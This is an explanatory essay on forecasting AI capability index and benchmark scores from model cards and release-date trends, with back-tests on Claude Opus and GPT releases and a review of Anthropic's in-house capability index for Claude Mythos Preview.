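# Forecasting the Benchmark Scores of Unreleased AI Models from Model Cards, and How Large the Errors Are

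## How an index score is computed from a model card

A model card, which some developers call a system card, is the document in which an AI developer reports a new model's test results and safety assessment. Developers usually publish it when they announce the model. Much of a card deals with safety, but forecasters mostly want the tables of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as maths problems or bugs to fix in real software, and the score is normally the percentage the model gets right. The developer usually runs these tests itself, and it chooses which results to include.

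People use such tables to estimate scores that have not yet been published, mainly on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. The ECI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number, on a scale where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Since April 2026, Anthropic's model cards have also included the company's own index, but its values are not directly comparable with the public ECI values, according to a web summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

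Epoch AI needs a minimum number of scores before it can compute an ECI, and it gets many of them from its own tests or from third-party leaderboards. That takes time, while the model card is available immediately. Some people would rather not wait, because the index is a quick gauge of whether AI progress is speeding up. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the ECI launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR uses to measure the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Others have bet on the index in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which settles on whatever Epoch reports at the end of the year, even if Epoch has changed its method by then.

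### From a table of scores to one number

The ECI is based on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. The method uses only the exam results to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty simultaneously. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) applied it to AI, treating models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. The paper used averages over whole benchmarks because results on single questions are often unavailable. This makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary, since a benchmark split into two halves of similar difficulty would count double.

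Each model has one number, its capability. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them in a single formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As capability increases, the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve from near zero towards 100%, and the slope sets how steeply it rises.

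Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so Epoch estimates them from a table of scores in which most cells are empty. It looks for the values that together best reproduce the filled cells. Models with results on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks. If the same models get 90% on one test and 20% on another, the second test must be harder, and a given score on it indicates higher capability in a new model. The data are sparse. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside rebuild from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab that also includes human test-takers, had scores for only 6% of its table, or about six per test-taker.

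Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. The zero and the unit therefore have to be chosen, and Epoch sets them by assigning fixed values to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The two anchor models have no published error bars because Epoch AI fixes their scores at 130 and 150. Epoch's fit is Bayesian, so it produces thousands of plausible complete solutions instead of a single best one, and Epoch shifts and stretches each solution until the anchors sit at those two values. Any other model's ECI is the average of its values across the solutions, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. That interval describes the model's position relative to the anchors, whose own capability nobody knows exactly.

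A 90% interval should contain the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right, but the formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say outright that this assumption is false. They adopted it for simplicity and then checked how well it worked, and it did fairly well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, so models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Some of that agreement arises because almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. It is harder to rank two frontier models (the most capable of their time) released three months apart, which is the comparison forecasters care about.

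*General capability and capabilities generally* argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps on the index's scale, much as they do for IQ, so a 10-point step may not mean the same at 100 as at 140, although in theory it should. This seems right, and it is a reason to be careful about comparing a 3-point error at one end of the scale with a 3-point error at the other. It matters less for forecasts of the index itself, which only have to match the number that Epoch publishes.

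### Which scores Epoch uses

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch runs 13 benchmarks itself (counting old and new versions of its FrontierMath tests separately), takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. Those 14 are mostly old tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, that have long been too easy for frontier models.

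A forecaster working from a new model card has the developer's score for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch's score for the same benchmark comes from its own run, which may use a different prompt or limit on computation, so the forecaster is partly predicting how much the two scores will differ. Epoch has a good reason for mixing its sources, because developers may publish only flattering results, whereas Epoch and the independent leaderboards publish their results whether or not they are flattering.

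A few more rules shape the number:

- A model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 (that is, 10% and 90%) after rescaling. If it qualifies, all its scores count, including the extreme ones. Older Epoch pages ask only for four scores of any size.
- Where a model has several settings, such as low and high thinking effort, Epoch takes the highest score on each benchmark. It combines only versions with the same name and release day.
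- Epoch rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. On a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing earns 25%, a raw score of 60% becomes about 47%.
- Where a benchmark has a known share of faulty questions, Epoch also rescales the top, so that the best achievable result counts as 100%.

Under the best-of-settings rule, an estimate from a card that reports only one setting may be a little low, because the highest of several noisy results tends to exceed a typical one.

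### Working backwards from a card

The full fit takes in every model and benchmark at once, but an outsider with a new card can take a shortcut. Epoch's code is public, as Epoch AI's *Overview* notes, so the difficulties and slopes are available. Hold them fixed, and the only unknown left is the new model's capability. Turning the formula round gives

capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

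where ln is the natural logarithm. With several scores, one looks for the capability whose predicted scores lie closest to the real ones. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes essentially this procedure, with least squares as the measure of closeness, for the separate maths and software indices that Epoch also publishes.

Two of Epoch's benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, while WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming problems, has a slope of 0.08. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 13 ECI points for ARC-AGI and about 35 for WeirdML.

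Suppose a model card lists scores of 80% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. The ARC-AGI score alone implies an ECI of 152.0, and the WeirdML score alone implies 150.0. A least-squares fit to both gives about 151.5. The result is closer to the ARC-AGI value because a one-point change in ECI changes the predicted ARC-AGI score more than the predicted WeirdML score, so moving away from the ARC-AGI value adds more to the squared error.

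If the scores are slightly off, through luck or a different test set-up, the ECI estimate moves by an amount that depends on the slope and on where the model sits along the curve. The shifts below are calculated as if the curve were straight near that point.

| | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| ECI implied by a score of 50% | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| Shift from a 5-percentage-point error there | about 1 | about 2.5 |
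| ECI implied by a score of 95% | 159.4 | 182.2 |
| Shift from a 2-percentage-point error there | about 2 | about 5 |

Near the top of the scale, an error less than half as large shifts the estimate twice as much. Errors upward also matter more than errors downward. On WeirdML, entering 93% instead of 95% lowers the estimate by 4.5 points, while entering 97% raises it by 6.6. The formula has no finite answer at exactly 100%, which is one reason Epoch caps scores at 99.9% before fitting.

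### Why a score of 95% says so little

The expected score on ARC-AGI rises from 25% to 72% as ECI goes from 140 to 150, but only from about 95.5% to 99.4% as ECI goes from 160 to 170. In the higher range, ordinary variation between two runs of the test could mask a ten-point gain in capability that would be obvious in the lower range.

*A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how precisely a score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, determines a model's ECI. A hypothetical score of 50% would give an ECI of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75, and a score of 95% would give 176, plus or minus 4. The essay notes that these widths come from a toy model in which scores are equally noisy everywhere, while real scores vary less near the extremes. Epoch's formula accounts for this: if a benchmark's noise is 5 percentage points for a model scoring 50%, it is about 2.2 points for a model scoring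 95%. With noise that shrinks this way, the error bar at 95% would be roughly 2.3 times as wide as at 50%, or about 1.7 ECI points in the essay's example instead of 4.

Undetected errors in a benchmark's answer key distort the estimate more for models that score near the top. If 3% of the key is wrong, a perfect model would score 97%, so a model that scores 95% is much closer to the ceiling than it looks. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and difficulty, correcting for these errors would raise that model's estimate from 159.4 to about 163.8. The same correction would add 0.3 points for a model that scores 50%.

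Scores of 40% or 50% on harder benchmarks are more informative than nearly saturated ones, but the difficulty of a new hard benchmark is itself uncertain. Nearly every earlier model has scored close to zero on it, so the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think that their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks for this reason. In the formula above, if the benchmark's difficulty is 3 points too high, the capability estimate is also 3 points too high. A frontier model's card may well contain a handful of nearly saturated scores and a couple of informative ones on benchmarks whose difficulty nobody knows well.

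### Why more scores help less than they should

Combining several benchmarks should reduce the error. If the ECI estimates from nine benchmark scores have independent errors of 3 points each, their average has an error of 1 point, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of scores.

That calculation assumes the errors are independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average of nine scores is off by about 2.2 points, and adding more scores would not bring that below 2.1.

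The errors from different benchmarks on a model card are likely to be correlated, because a model can be consistently better at some kinds of task than others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, smaller pattern in benchmark results after general capability, in which models are strong in agentic tasks (those where a model works through many steps with tools) and weak in vision and perhaps maths. Anthropic's Claude models tend to have this profile. Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Five coding benchmarks on a Claude model's card would therefore repeat much the same error five times. By Epoch's domain indices, a model can have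 a maths ECI of 160 while its general ECI is 155, so a forecaster who saw only its maths results would overestimate its general ECI by 5 points.

The developer's choice of benchmarks could also push every estimate upwards. Ho and colleagues tested for this by splitting benchmarks from 2024 and later into those that at least one major developer had reported and those that none had. Capability estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher on the paper's own scale, or about 3 ECI points when converted using the two anchor models. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the result wasn't statistically significant. The test is weak evidence either way, but a 3-point bias would matter to a forecaster, and every benchmark in a model card belongs to the first group.

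### Three different errors

When a forecast of an ECI value turns out wrong, at least three things may have gone wrong, and they call for different remedies.

A model's score on the same benchmark can vary with chance, the prompt, the software around the model and the amount of computation it may use. In Ho and colleagues' fit of 1,324 scores, the mean squared error was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. Uneven skill profiles also contribute to that error, so the part due to this variation must be smaller. Near the middle of the curve, a 10-point miss, twice the 5 points in the example above, moves the estimate by about 2 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 5 on WeirdML.

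Even perfectly measured scores would give a wrong ECI if the benchmark difficulties and slopes were inaccurate, if the model card covered an unrepresentative set of skills, or if the forecaster's procedure differed from Epoch's. Epoch also refits all models jointly, so a model's ECI may change when Epoch adds data on other models. Changes to Epoch's method can change it further.

Projecting from one model to the next adds error only when the forecaster has no card yet and has to extend a trend from earlier models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier advances by 0.55 of their units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly 13 ECI points a year, and plausibly anywhere from 11 to 16. The interval covers only uncertainty about the average pace, not how far a single model may land above or below the trend or whether the pace will change. When they repeated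 the exercise as if it were September 2024, the trend was slightly too low for the following year because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just after the cut-off.

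## Predicting the next Claude Opus from the last one

Before a new model's card is published, a forecaster has no benchmark scores from which to estimate its ECI. The forecaster can instead add the amount the index usually rises in the time between two releases to the previous model's ECI. Claude Opus is convenient for testing this method because Anthropic released seven versions between May 2025 and July 2026, and Epoch has scored all of them.

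### How fast the index rises

Using ECI data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini. This is the slope of a straight line through 13 models, each of which had the highest ECI of any reasoning model when it came out. A second line, through 10 record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by only 6 points a year. The division into two groups is a bit rough, since Epoch treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

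An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, split the data by date instead and found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024. The two analyses date the change differently, but in both the pace nearly doubled or more than doubled.

Fourteen points a year is about 1.2 points a month, so the forecasting rule is

forecast = predecessor's ECI + 14 × (days between releases / 365)

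### Six forecasts of an Opus model

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, came out 73 days earlier and has an ECI of 149.97. At the trend of 14 points a year, the expected gain over 73 days is 14 × 73/365 = 2.8 points, so the forecast is 152.8. This is 2.2 points below the actual score of 155.0.

The table repeats this for each Opus model after Opus 4, which came out on 22 May 2025 and has an ECI of 143.0. The dates and scores are from Epoch's September data, and a plus sign means the model beat the forecast. The misses are calculated from unrounded scores.

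| Model | Released | Days since predecessor | Trend adds | Forecast | Actual ECI | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 75 | 2.9 | 145.9 | 144.4 | −1.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 | 4.3 | 148.7 | 150.0 | +1.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | 2.8 | 152.8 | 155.0 | +2.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | 2.7 | 157.7 | 155.9 | −1.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 1.6 | 157.5 | 157.7 | +0.2 |
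| Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 57 | 2.2 | 159.9 | 161.6 | +1.7 |

The rule's average absolute error is 1.4 points. Predicting no change each time would have given 3.1 points, so the rule removes a bit more than half of the error.

A forecast of no change is easy to beat, though, because every Opus has scored higher than the one before. Three of the gaps between releases lasted 70 to 75 days, and scores rose by 1.4, 5.0 and 1.0 points over them. The rule predicted nearly the same gain for all three because the only information it uses about a new model is the time since the last one.

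Starting from the predecessor's score helps because that score already reflects how Opus tends to trail the frontier. Epoch's trend line runs through record-setting models, and all seven Opus models sit 2 to 6 points below it. For the six models in the table, forecasts read from the line at each release date would have been too high every time, by 3.6 points on average.

A miss of 1.4 points is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's 90% interval for Opus 5 runs from 158.9 to 164.7, which includes the forecast of 159.9. Every other forecast in the table except the one for Opus 4.6 also falls within its model's interval. It would be hard to show that even a much better rule was more accurate using only six models with scores this uncertain.

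The same data also cover OpenAI's main GPT line, which went from GPT-5 through 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the Pro, Codex and smaller versions. The rule misses by 1.5 points on average over those five steps, compared with 2.4 for a forecast of no change. The last three misses are all below 0.6 points. But GPT-5.1 came out 98 days after GPT-5 and scored 149.6, slightly below GPT-5, so the rule overshot by 4.1 points. If the Opus misses followed a bell curve, about 90% of forecasts should land within 3 points, so a miss that large would be unusual.

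### What a real forecaster would not have known

These forecasts use information from after the event, in three ways.

The back-test takes its slope from Epoch's line, which was fitted to 13 models released up to June 2026. None of them is an Opus, so the line isn't tested on the data it was fitted to, but someone forecasting Opus 4.1 in August 2025 wouldn't have had the later models. The slope hardly affects the forecasts over such short gaps between releases. Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate converts to between 11 and 16 points a year, and across that range the average error on the Opus models varies only between 1.6 and 1.3 points.

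The choice of slope matters a lot over longer periods. Forecasting Opus 5 directly from Opus 4, released fourteen months earlier, gives 159.4 with a slope of 14 points per year, which is 2.2 points too low. A slope of 11 gives 155.9, which is 5.7 points too low.

The forecast also depends on the release date, which Anthropic doesn't announce far ahead. An error of one month in that date shifts the forecast by 1.2 points. A forecaster who always assumed the average gap of 71 days would have missed by 1.7 points instead of 1.4. This small difference suggests that most of the rule's advantage over predicting "no change" comes from expecting a typical improvement, and that the exact timing adds little.

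The refitted scores are harder to deal with. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gave Epoch's initial score for Opus 5 as 159. By 1 September it had risen to 161.6, a change of about 2.6 points, which is larger than any forecast error in the table.

Against the initial score, the forecast of 159.9 for Opus 5 would have been about a point too high instead of 1.7 points too low. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the forecast starts from the September score for Opus 4.8, which may have been different in July. If a refit moves both models' scores by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same and the forecast is no worse. The forecast can become less accurate if only the newest model's score moves, which is fairly likely while Epoch is still collecting results for that model. A proper back-test would use the table from the day before each release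 and compare each forecast with a score from a date fixed in advance.

The rule also needs a predecessor, which Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of a new and more capable Anthropic line, didn't have.

### The autumn 2026 models

A fairer test uses models released after Epoch fitted its line, and there are three useful pairs. Anthropic followed Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, whose launch Reuters reported on 22 September 2026. It also replaced Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2. (Fable is the version of the Mythos model with strong safeguards against misuse.) OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It launched the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

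Epoch's scores for the new models are 167 for Opus 5.5 and 174 for each of the other two.

| New model | Predecessor's ECI | Days between | Forecast | Actual ECI | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 161.6 | 60 | 163.9 | 167 | +3.1 |
| Fable 5.2 | 165 | at most 77 | at most 168.0 | 174 | at least +6.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 166 | 75 | 168.9 | 174 | +5.1 |

All three beat the forecast by more than the largest error in the Opus back-test. The rule was still more accurate than predicting no change, which would have missed by 5 to 9 points.

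The uncertain launch date of Fable 5.2 makes little difference. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, and the testing firm Signal65 (2026) scored it the next day. Fable 5.2 was available by 17 November, when *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it first on Artificial Analysis' capability index. The trend therefore added at most 3 points over that period, and an earlier launch would make the miss larger.

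The predecessors' scores matter more, because Epoch's pages disagree on them by about a point. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166. Another Epoch page, from September, lists it at 167, which would reduce that miss to 4.1. Lee also lists Fable 5.1 at 164, which would raise the Fable miss to at least 7. None of these figures brings either miss close to 1.4.

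Epoch AI said that both scores of 174 lie above the earlier trend. How surprising they are depends on how far models normally scatter around the trend line, and Epoch had published a 90% prediction interval in September for judging this. To build it, Epoch refitted the trend in 500 resampled versions of the index to capture uncertainty about the line, then added the usual scatter of individual models around each refitted line. For 17 November, the trend value is 168.2, and the interval runs from about 164.7 to 174.3.

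GPT-6.2 Astra is almost 6 points above the line but just inside the interval. Fable 5.2 may be outside it, because the upper limit does not reach 174.0 until around 11 November and Anthropic may have launched the model before then. One result this close to the upper limit would be unremarkable, since about one in twenty should land above it. Two within a few weeks are harder to dismiss as chance, but they are probably not independent, because the companies may be using similar new methods and Epoch scores both models with the same benchmarks.

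The jump also seems to be recent. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, within a point of the trend line. Rising from 166 to 174 in 75 days is a pace of about 39 points a year, nearly three times the trend, but two models are too few to extrapolate a yearly rate from.

Some of the jump could be an artefact of a change in method. Epoch based its September interval on the older, resampling version of the index and has since switched to a Bayesian one. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. Both versions keep GPT-5 at 150, but the new method could stretch the scale above that point. It would have to stretch the distance above GPT-5 by about a third to account for the whole surprise. That would also have raised GPT-6 Astra from 166 to roughly 171, so comparing Astra's old and new scores in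 the same table would show whether the scale stretched that much.

The improvement is probably real. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, has GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above GPT-6 Astra on its index, but the scale is different, so this can't confirm the size of the ECI jump. Models with top scores can also fall short in practice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch gave these two models and four others real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

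The trend has broken before, when o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, more than 8 points above the line for models without reasoning and well outside that line's 90% interval. A forecaster adding 6 points a year to the last model would have badly underestimated its score, and would then have needed several more releases to learn that the new pace was 14 points a year. The November scores could be the start of another break, or two good models that happened to arrive together. Until more models arrive, I would keep the slope at 14 and allow a much wider error than the Opus back-test suggests, something like Epoch's ten-point interval.

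### Forecasting a benchmark from a release date

Forecasters often want a score on a particular benchmark instead of an index. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of predicting such scores up to two years ahead.

Their simplest methods use an S-shaped curve to predict a model's benchmark score directly from its release date or from the computation used to train it. The other four first use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability from the date or the computation, then use an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. The measure is either PC-1, the single number that best summarises how a model's scores on many benchmarks vary together, or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

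The same two steps work with the ECI. Epoch's trend gives an ECI of 168.0 for 12 November 2026, with an interval from 164.5 to 174.1. WeirdML has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08, so the expected score is 86%, with an interval from 82% to 91%. The ECI interval is almost ten points wide, but the score interval spans only nine percentage points because the curve is already flattening at this level.

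Pimpale and colleagues back-tested each method on 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method on the first group to predict the second, then on the first two to predict the third, and so on. This is stricter than the Opus back-test because no forecast could draw on later models. The table shows the typical error (the root mean square, which gives large misses more weight) for models that were at the frontier.

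| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

These are percentage points, which correspond to different amounts of ECI on different benchmarks, so they can't be compared directly with the 1.4 ECI points.

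Much of the error seems to arise in the second step. When the researchers used each model's real Elo instead of a forecast, the typical error was still 8.0 points, and with the real PC-1 it was 6.8. The comparison is loose because those two figures cover all the models, not only the frontier ones, but it suggests that a forecaster who predicted general ability perfectly would still be several points off on any given benchmark.

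The team then chose the method that forecasts from release date through Elo. It came second in the back-test, but almost every public frontier model had an Elo rating, while many lacked the benchmark results that PC-1 requires. Elo shares a weakness with the ECI, because a rating is only meaningful relative to the other models in the pool, and the pool changes.

The two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, in January 2026 were 54% for models in a simple set-up and 87% for the best systems anyone had built around a model. The simple set-up had a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a cap of 50 messages. The distinction matters because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple set-up and 62% in the best public one.

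By December 2025 the leading scores were 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 80.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro (Buntz, 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*). These developer-reported scores are more comparable to the 87% forecast, which was therefore about 6 points too high. That error is decent for a forecast made almost a year ahead, and smaller than the method's typical error in the back-test.

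Surprisingly, the forecast was too high. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method ignored the gains from letting models compute for longer while answering, and those gains did arrive. One possible reason for the overestimate is that their S-curve assumes a perfect score is attainable. If some of the tasks are faulty, the real curve flattens out sooner.

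The 80.9% doesn't refute the lower forecast of 54%, because the developers were free to use better set-ups than the simple one. Testing that forecast would require running the late-2025 models with the same three tools and the same 50-message limit.

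## Anthropic's own capability estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview had no predecessor to extrapolate from, but its model card included a new kind of information, the developer's own estimate of the model's overall capability. Anthropic published the card on 7 April 2026 and gave the model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. The estimate in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) comes from an in-house version of the ECI. The day after publication, the company revised the wording to call it the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, to avoid confusion with Epoch's public leaderboard.

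Anthropic cares mostly about how fast the index rises, while forecasters mostly want to know how high it is. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. If the index keeps rising at its usual pace, Anthropic can rule out such a speed-up. If it rises faster, the company has to find out why, because AI is only one possible cause.

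### How Anthropic built the index

Anthropic applied Epoch's statistical method to a different table of scores. The table covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Outsiders can apply the method to public scores, but they can't recompute the AECI.

The two halves of this table hardly overlap, because other companies' models mostly have scores on public benchmarks and the internal benchmarks mostly have scores for Claude models. Anthropic fits both halves together to put all the benchmarks on one scale of difficulty, but only a few shared models and tests link them. If the shared models happened to underperform on one half's benchmarks, the fit would overestimate how hard those benchmarks are and how capable the other models tested on them are.

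An error in the links would shift the Claude models by roughly the same amount, so it would distort a comparison between Claude and GPT models more than one between two Claude models. For this reason, Anthropic warns that AECI values are not directly comparable with public ones. For example, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists that model at 157, while Anthropic's value in May 2026 was 154.1.

Anthropic treats each of a model's settings as a separate model and keeps the one with the highest AECI, whereas Epoch takes the best results across settings, so it may credit a model with a mix of results that no single setting achieved.

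### Why the error bars are wide

Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its scores on them fall on the flat upper part of the curve. Anthropic attributes the large error bars on the model's capability estimate to the shortage of harder benchmarks.

To draw those bars, Anthropic refits the whole index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With 100 refits, each end of the interval depends on the two or three most extreme results on that side, so the ends are rather noisy.

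The April card shows the score only as a dot on a chart. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on LessWrong, puts the dot at about 161. Anthropic first gave the interval in numbers in June, in the card for its next models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That card gives the best-scoring version of Mythos Preview a score of 158.91, with an interval from 156.19 to 162.84. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, as one would expect when many of the scores are close to the ceiling.

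Even this interval may be too narrow. Any two 80% subsets share most of their benchmarks, so their results differ less than results from two independently chosen sets would. For a simple average of independent scores, the spread across such subsets is only half the true sampling error. The AECI isn't a simple average, and Anthropic doesn't mention a correction. If the true error were also twice the spread here, the interval for Mythos Preview would run from about 153.5 to 167.

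Anthropic, too, worried most about the choice of benchmarks. A different reasonable selection could raise or lower the score, depending on whether it favoured the model's strengths. Anthropic used the capability benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledged that this is also a selection. When METR assessed the later Mythos 5.1, it received scores from 212 benchmarks, according to Anthropic, while the AECI for that model uses 46.

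### A ratio between 1.86 and 4.28

Anthropic measures a change of pace by plotting its models' scores against their dates and fitting two straight lines that meet at a chosen model. It then divides the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one. The calculation uses few points because it includes only models that scored higher than every previous Anthropic model.

The ratio of the two slopes depends heavily on where the lines meet. If they meet at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. If at Opus 4.5, it rises from 15.5 to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. Anthropic also tried joining the lines at an earlier model, which gives a ratio of 2.00. These ratios fall on both sides of the doubling that the company's policy is concerned with.

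The highest ratio is also the most sensitive to errors in the scores. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 61 days before Mythos Preview, so an error of one point in either model's score changes the slope between them by 365/61, or about 6 points a year. With an earlier slope of 15.7 points a year, this changes the ratio by almost 0.4.

The interval that Anthropic printed in June runs from 2.7 points below the estimate to 3.9 points above it. Applied to the April slope of 67.4 points a year, these errors would give a slope between 51 and 91, or a ratio between 3.3 and 5.8. This range leaves out the error in the score of Opus 4.6, but the two models' errors don't simply add up, because some affect both scores alike and cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

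Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview are 134 days apart, so a one-point error changes the slope between them by only 2.7 points a year. The ratio of 1.86 is therefore less sensitive to such errors, but it makes the jump look smaller because the later line also has to pass near Opus 4.6.

The slope and the ratio depend on the announcement date as much as on the score. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the slope after Opus 4.6 would have been about 45 points a year instead of 67, and the ratio 2.9 instead of 4.28.

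Slopes between neighbouring models vary a lot even when nothing unusual is happening. On Epoch's public index, scores rose at a rate of 25 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but only 5 points a year from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. A forecaster who fitted a new line starting at Opus 4.5 in February would have announced that the usual pace of 14 points a year had nearly doubled, and would have had to withdraw that claim in April.

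Anthropic checked for this danger by refitting the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it arrives. It also left out families of benchmarks and groups of models in turn, and reports that the ratio stayed relatively stable. These are the right tests, but the card has no numbers for either of them. Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue with future models, which is the question that matters most to forecasters.

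### What Anthropic thinks caused the jump

Because the ratio may exceed 2, Anthropic had to argue that AI had not caused the acceleration. It interviewed the people involved, who attributed the identifiable gains to human research done without much help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details are commercially sensitive. It gave external reviewers some more detail.

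Any AI help that went into building Mythos Preview came from older models, so the slope up to Mythos Preview doesn't measure how much Mythos Preview itself speeds up research. Anthropic also followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own, and found them overstated. In some of these cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

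Anthropic's last argument relies on a survey in which its technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without any AI. Because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. METR later said it suspected the fourfold figure was too high. If so, Anthropic's conclusion is more likely to be right, but the survey is a poor way to tell when the threshold is near.

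### Opus 4.7 lands on the old line

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and its model card nine days after Mythos Preview. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the card's passage on this estimate. Anthropic fitted a line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, which is within the normal error, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At 13.6 points a year, a gain of 5.8 points takes about five months.

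The commenter took this as a sign that Mythos Preview had not accelerated Anthropic's research enough to improve the next Opus. The evidence for that is weak, because Anthropic's staff first had access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 51 days before the release of Opus 4.7, and much of the work on Opus 4.7 was probably complete by the time they got access. The result is better evidence about forecasting, since a forecast that applied the steeper slope from Mythos Preview to the next Opus would have been far too high.

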